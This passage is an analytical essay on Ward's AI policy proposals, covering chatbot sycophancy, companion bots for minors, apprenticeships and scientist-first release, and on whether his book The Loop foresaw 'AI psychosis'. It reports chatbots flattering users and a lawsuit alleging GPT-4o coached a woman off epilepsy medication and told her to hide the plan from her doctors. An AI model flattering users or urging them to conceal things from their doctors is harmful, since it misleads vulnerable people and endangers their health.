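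He would first like companies to reduce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, and anthropomorphism, which here means designing a machine so that people treat it as a person. He said that the product doesn't need either to work and that both are marketing. He worries that people who have their most satisfying conversation of the day with a chatbot will stop wanting to talk to anyone else.

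Ward's own example shows why companies might refuse to make their chatbots colder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more neutral GPT-5 in 2025, users complained because they liked the flattery. A company that makes this change may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law could bind every company at once, but legislators would have to define flattery. They could much more easily ban chatbots from saying "I", but Ward gave no evidence that this causes the harm.

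Ward noted that Illinois had already made it illegal to present AI as a therapist. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o, according to Bowdoin College's weekly news digest (Bowdoin, 2026). The digest also covered a lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the model coached her through tapering off her medication and advised her to hide the plan from her doctors.

Ward's second proposal is to keep companion chatbots, which pose as a friend or a girlfriend, away from anyone under 18. He first said "AI chatbots" but then narrowed it to companions; a ban on all chatbots would also cover homework help. He called the research "really strong" but didn't cite any. The main difficulty is enforcement, because a company would have to check everyone's age, including adults who would rather not show identification. Teenagers can also ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same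 role. Ward wasn't sure whether this should be a federal law or left to the states. Character.AI, his example, had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

His third proposal is for companies to pay apprentices a living wage. He argued that if AI does the bookkeeping and clerical work that companies used to give to new graduates, then in four or five years nobody will have the experience to manage people or handle a complicated sale. But one company would pay for the training and another could hire the apprentice afterward, so every company would have an interest in leaving the training to others.

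A more basic objection is that AI may learn the second job before the apprentice does. Ward seems to take this possibility seriously, since he said later in the interview that he was no longer convinced there would be a job for everybody. If he is right, apprenticeships are a temporary measure, and the larger problem is how people without jobs will support themselves. Ward mentioned universal basic income, which he used to think was for "someday".

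The fourth idea is to give AI to scientists for about five years before selling it to the public. Ward reasons that AI is good at recognizing patterns, which many scientists need to do, and that companies are selling products like AI girlfriends before anyone understands their effects. But ChatGPT had been on sale for about three years when he said this, so it was too late to start with scientists. Consumer products also help pay for the models that scientists use. The proposal makes more sense as a rule for particular new products, such as AI companions, than for AI as a whole.

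Ward doesn't expect governments to act before people get hurt. His hopeful example is the backup camera, which lawmakers from both parties required because drivers were backing over and killing a small number of children each year, often their own. He said the rule applied to new cars after 2013, but Congress passed the law in 2008 and it didn't fully take effect until May 2018. The delay makes the example less encouraging, because everyone agreed about the harm and the camera was a cheap, proven solution, and neither is true of most of what Ward wants to regulate.

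### Did *The Loop* predict this?

According to the Urgent Futures biography, *The Loop* "predicted the AI psychosis in which society is currently mired". AI psychosis is an informal name for delusions that appear or get worse during long conversations with a chatbot. The book's argument is instead about the narrowing of ordinary choices among mostly healthy people. A sycophantic chatbot can have nearly the opposite effect, by reinforcing a belief that almost no one but the user holds.

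The book's warnings about mistaking a machine for an expert and about companies profiting from impulse help explain part of the problem, since both apply to someone who trusts a chatbot too much. But saying that Ward "predicted" the problem credits him with foreseeing every way a later product would exploit a weakness, which is more than identifying the weakness.

His forecast on TODAY about how people would talk with friends has held up better, since people now ask chatbots to write difficult messages. The part about hiring was less of a prediction, because employers were already using software to screen applicants.

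Andrew Keen, who had interviewed Ward when the book came out, spoke to him again in late 2025. Keen On America's summary describes Ward as "moderately vindicated but more pessimistic", on the grounds that people are handing decisions to AI at an accelerating pace. This supports the book's claim that people will give up choices when they can, but it is little evidence of whether their choices are narrowing or their judgment is getting worse. Ward told The Creative Process that he worries about people losing their "internal compass" in 20 years, so it is too early to judge that part of the argument.

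Ward's evidence that the damage has already begun was thin. He told Keen that students at Berkeley couldn't tell reading a book from reading an AI summary of it. Keen put Ward's conclusions to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and its reply fairly described them as "anecdotal". A few months later Ward was much more optimistic about young people. He told Modern CTO that children see AI clearly and call older people who use it too much "clankers". The word comes from *Star Wars* and is more often an insult for the machines, but either use suggests some resistance.

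Ward also admitted to Keen that the section on how to fight back was the weakest part of his book, and that he still had no concrete solutions. His proposals on Modern CTO are more concrete. They could reduce people's attachment to chatbots and preserve some entry-level jobs, but none would stop a system trained on people's past choices from offering them more of the same.
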